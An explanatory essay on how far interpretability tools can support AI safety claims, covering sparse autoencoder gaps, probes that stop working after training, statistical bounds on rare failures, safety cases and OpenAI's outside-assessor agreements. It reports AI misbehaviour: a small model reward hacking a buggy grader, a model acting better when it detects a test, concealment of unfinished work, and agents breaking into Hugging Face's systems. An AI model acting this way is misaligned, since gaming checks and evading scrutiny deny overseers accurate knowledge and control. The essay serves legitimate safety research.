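Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of activation variance it explains, but this is a poor measure of how well it covers rare behaviour. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million and, on that token, accounts for as much variance as everything else combined. The feature then contributes only about a millionth of the total variance. An autoencoder could lack it and still explain 99.99 per cent of the variance, even if the feature led to the model's worst replies.

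Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data from known features so that they could count how many the autoencoders missed. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent. The share could be higher or lower in a real language model, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Better reconstruction may not solve the problem, since *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is in practice.

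Researchers can measure a dictionary's coverage of one behaviour at a time. They take cases in which the model misbehaves, replace its activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, discard the remainder and let the model continue. If the misbehaviour stops, it probably depended on something in the remainder. The remainder can matter a great deal, as it did for whole replies in Gemma 2. But this test requires examples of the behaviour, so it can't measure coverage of a failure that nobody has seen.

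Partial coverage may still be useful. In the introduction to his 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Its usefulness depends largely on whether the tool misses concepts at random or always misses the same ones. If a model uses a concept five times, a tool that misses each use at random 10 per cent of the time has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing all five, but a tool that lacks a tenth of the concepts altogether will miss those every time. Dictionaries are prone to the second problem, because a feature absent from the dictionary is missing for every prompt.

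### After the next update

A finding about a model's internals can go out of date even when an update barely changes the weights. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, GRPO changed the weight matrices by only about 0.03 per cent on average, but the last layer's activations on identical text changed by about 25 per cent. Random weight changes of the same size moved the late activations roughly a hundredth as much. A probe on the late layers might therefore stop working after such a small update.

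Sinha and colleagues found that the effects they measured varied between models, so they conclude that claims about an algorithm's internal effects should be limited to the base architecture and the layer examined. They cite work in which DPO made toxicity harder to detect with a probe in early layers but shifted the information to later ones. A developer who kept using an early-layer probe would record a fall in toxicity, but part of that fall would only reflect the information moving to later layers. Optimising a model against an internal measure can also make that measure unreliable.

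If a probe for deception stops firing after an update, the model may have become more honest or the probe may have stopped working. To tell which, the developer can train a copy of the new model to deceive and check whether the probe fires. The check is imperfect, because deception taught for a test may look different inside the network from deception that arises in ordinary training, but it would at least detect a probe that no longer works at all.

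### Claims of absence

The hardest thing to establish about a deployed system is that it doesn't do something. Suppose testers run 10,000 conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

If testers see no failures in about 10,000 conversations, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03 per cent, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. A rate of 0.03 per cent would still mean 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million, the testers would need about 300 million conversations without a failure.

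This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the testers' conversations are a random sample of those users will have and that the graders notice every failure. If graders miss half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.06 per cent. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, its failure rate in the tests may be a poor guide to its failure rate elsewhere.

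An internal finding could help by identifying which conversations to read. Suppose researchers establish that a model gives dangerous advice only when a certain feature exceeds a threshold, and that the feature does so in one conversation in 10,000. They could screen 100 million conversations automatically and read only the 10,000 above the threshold. If none contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 in 100 million. Reading 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finding no failures would give a bound of about 30,000 in 100 million.

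It is hard to show that the model gives dangerous advice only when the feature is above the threshold. Reading 10,000 conversations from below the threshold isn't enough, because this would again leave room for about 30,000 failures. Researchers need a reason, based on how the network computes, why the model can't produce that advice through some other mechanism. Ablating the feature can show that it is necessary for the failures researchers already know about, but an unfamiliar failure might not involve it.

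A screen that misses a few failures would be acceptable if its miss rate were known. If the feature exceeds the threshold in 90 per cent of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 3 to about 3.3 in 100 million. But researchers can estimate this percentage only from failures they have already collected. OpenAI faces this limitation in practice. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company uses activation probes as a first screen for misaligned behaviour but is still assessing whether they catch unfamiliar kinds.

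Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the cleanest argument against catastrophe was probably that existing models lacked the necessary capabilities. It acknowledged having no obvious way yet to rule out certain threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. Interpretability would have to supply the missing argument for such models, and no experiment on a production model has come close to doing so.

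### What internals add to reading the replies

An accurate internal measure is of little use if an easier check works just as well. The experimenter who trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct also tested whether a probe could detect reward hacking. The task was to add and subtract a series of numbers, and the program that graded the answers had a deliberate bug that made it also accept the total you get by treating every minus sign as a plus.

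At first the model never found the loophole, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then made the sums longer, printed the wrong total in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer, and included an example that copied it. Within about five training steps, the model copied the wrong total every time, and its true accuracy fell from 0.64 to zero.

A linear probe on the model's activations separated cheating replies from honest ones with a score of 0.998 out of 1. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt made no mistakes, and the size of the answer alone gave a score of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, the probe scored 0.565, close to chance, so it gave no early warning.

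The experimenter then tried to produce better-disguised cheating by withholding the reward unless the reply contained several lines of working. Cheating almost disappeared, and accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The experiment therefore never produced the kind of cheating a probe might be useful for. It also covers only one very small model and one artificial task, with a single run for each setting. A probe adds little when a program can check the answer exactly. RLHF has no such check when its reward model is fitted to human judgements, so probes might be more useful there.

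Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on a more realistic problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which require little compute. Because of this and related results, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

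*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks. The autoencoders initially looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results. The paper doesn't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other purposes.

These comparisons are evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against interpretability in general, because linear probes also read activations. The stronger evidence for looking inside a model comes from the bias feature in Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama model and the persona feature in GPT-4o, which revealed problems that questioning the models had missed. But the researchers had planted both problems, so they knew roughly what to expect.

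For a deployed system, developers should report how many failures an internal method catches that a check of the replies would miss. Suppose the internal method and the check each catch 95 failures out of 100. The internal method adds nothing if both miss the same five, but if their misses are independent, both would miss only about one failure in 400. False alarms also matter, because a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent across 100 million conversations would send about a million harmless ones for review.

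### Complete understanding or useful tools

Results like these have changed what some researchers hope to achieve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real problem. Neel Nanda once hoped for a full account of what a model computes, but a forum post, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him as saying that networks are too messy for interpretability to give the robust guarantees some people want. He still considers partial understanding useful for safety.

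Other researchers think it is too early to give up the larger aim. A developer has every weight and can repeat any computation, so nothing inside the network is hidden in principle. Researchers still lack a way to make sense of it, but better methods might provide one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability compete with methods that take fewer resources and don't look inside the model. The research that beats those methods survives, but it may not be the research that best explains the network. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that people can seldom predict the uses of the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's theories.

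The pragmatic researchers have the stronger case when a simple test can show whether a tool works. A probe that detects harmful requests is useful even if nobody understands the rest of the network. But no number of such probes can justify the claim that a behaviour arises only through one mechanism. Researchers in the ambitious programme want to be able to justify such claims, a goal the pragmatic researchers give up.

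The ambitious programme could still show that a model never does something, even if the model has no unique explanation. The small XOR networks had many accurate explanations, and any one of them would prove that a network never answers "true" when both inputs are true. Accuracy is the harder requirement, because an account that predicts 99.9 per cent of a model's replies could be wrong about 100,000 in 100 million, which is too many to rule out a rare failure. It would be a convincing advance if researchers could take a model that had passed extensive tests, predict a rare failure from its weights alone, and then trigger it.

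### What a safety case would have to argue

Developers can combine internal evidence with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are established practice in safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

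The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main safeguards. Developers would clean their training data, avoid rewarding models for exploiting the tests, and monitor agents as they work. They would also track how often a model detects that it is being tested, and stop the run if the rate passes a threshold. Internal evidence could be particularly useful for tracking this, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its output.

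A developer may want to argue that a training run did not teach a model to hide unfinished work. It could show that the graders penalised this behaviour and that monitors found little of it in the transcripts. It could also compare how active a concealment feature was before and after the run, which might reveal cases the monitors had missed. If the feature had not become more active, the developer would need to show that it still activates on known examples of concealment and that the dictionary captures most of what causes them. The developer should also state what result would have counted against its claim, such as a doubling of the feature's activation on real tasks, because reviewers might otherwise see only the favourable comparisons.

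OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. After the reinforcement learning run, the developer may train the model further, then store it at lower precision and give it new tools. The safety case for deployment therefore needs a separate argument that the findings about the model's internals still hold. OpenAI has since made safety cases part of its process. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and it could repeat the tests at each review.

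IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that under the guidelines several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs went, for instance if it had generated training data or graded another model. Interpretability researchers could use such a record to identify which later models to examine for the same mechanism.

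In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer might then cite an internal probe to argue that it should be allowed to build a more capable system, which would make it more important for someone else to check the probe.

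### What outside checkers can see

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. An outsider with all of these could repeat many of the before-and-after comparisons that so far only developers could make on their own models.

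The actual agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether they have tried to do so in internal use. Even with full access, neither of Apollo's questions would be easy to answer, because the first requires evidence about what caused a behaviour, and answering no to the second requires showing that no attempt occurred.

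Goodfire's work is the most relevant because its researchers will analyse model internals during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, though Goodfire plans to publish some of them. Apollo has committed to two public reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

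Zvi argues that none of this amounts to the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism and also objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

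An assessor checking an internal finding would also need time to run new experiments, including on prompts that the developer had not chosen. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the outside researchers who investigated the attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

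METR said in October that outside evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have roughly the same access as an employee to code and infrastructure, including the training code. An assessor needs the training code to check claims about what caused a mechanism, because they can't repeat a stage of training without it.
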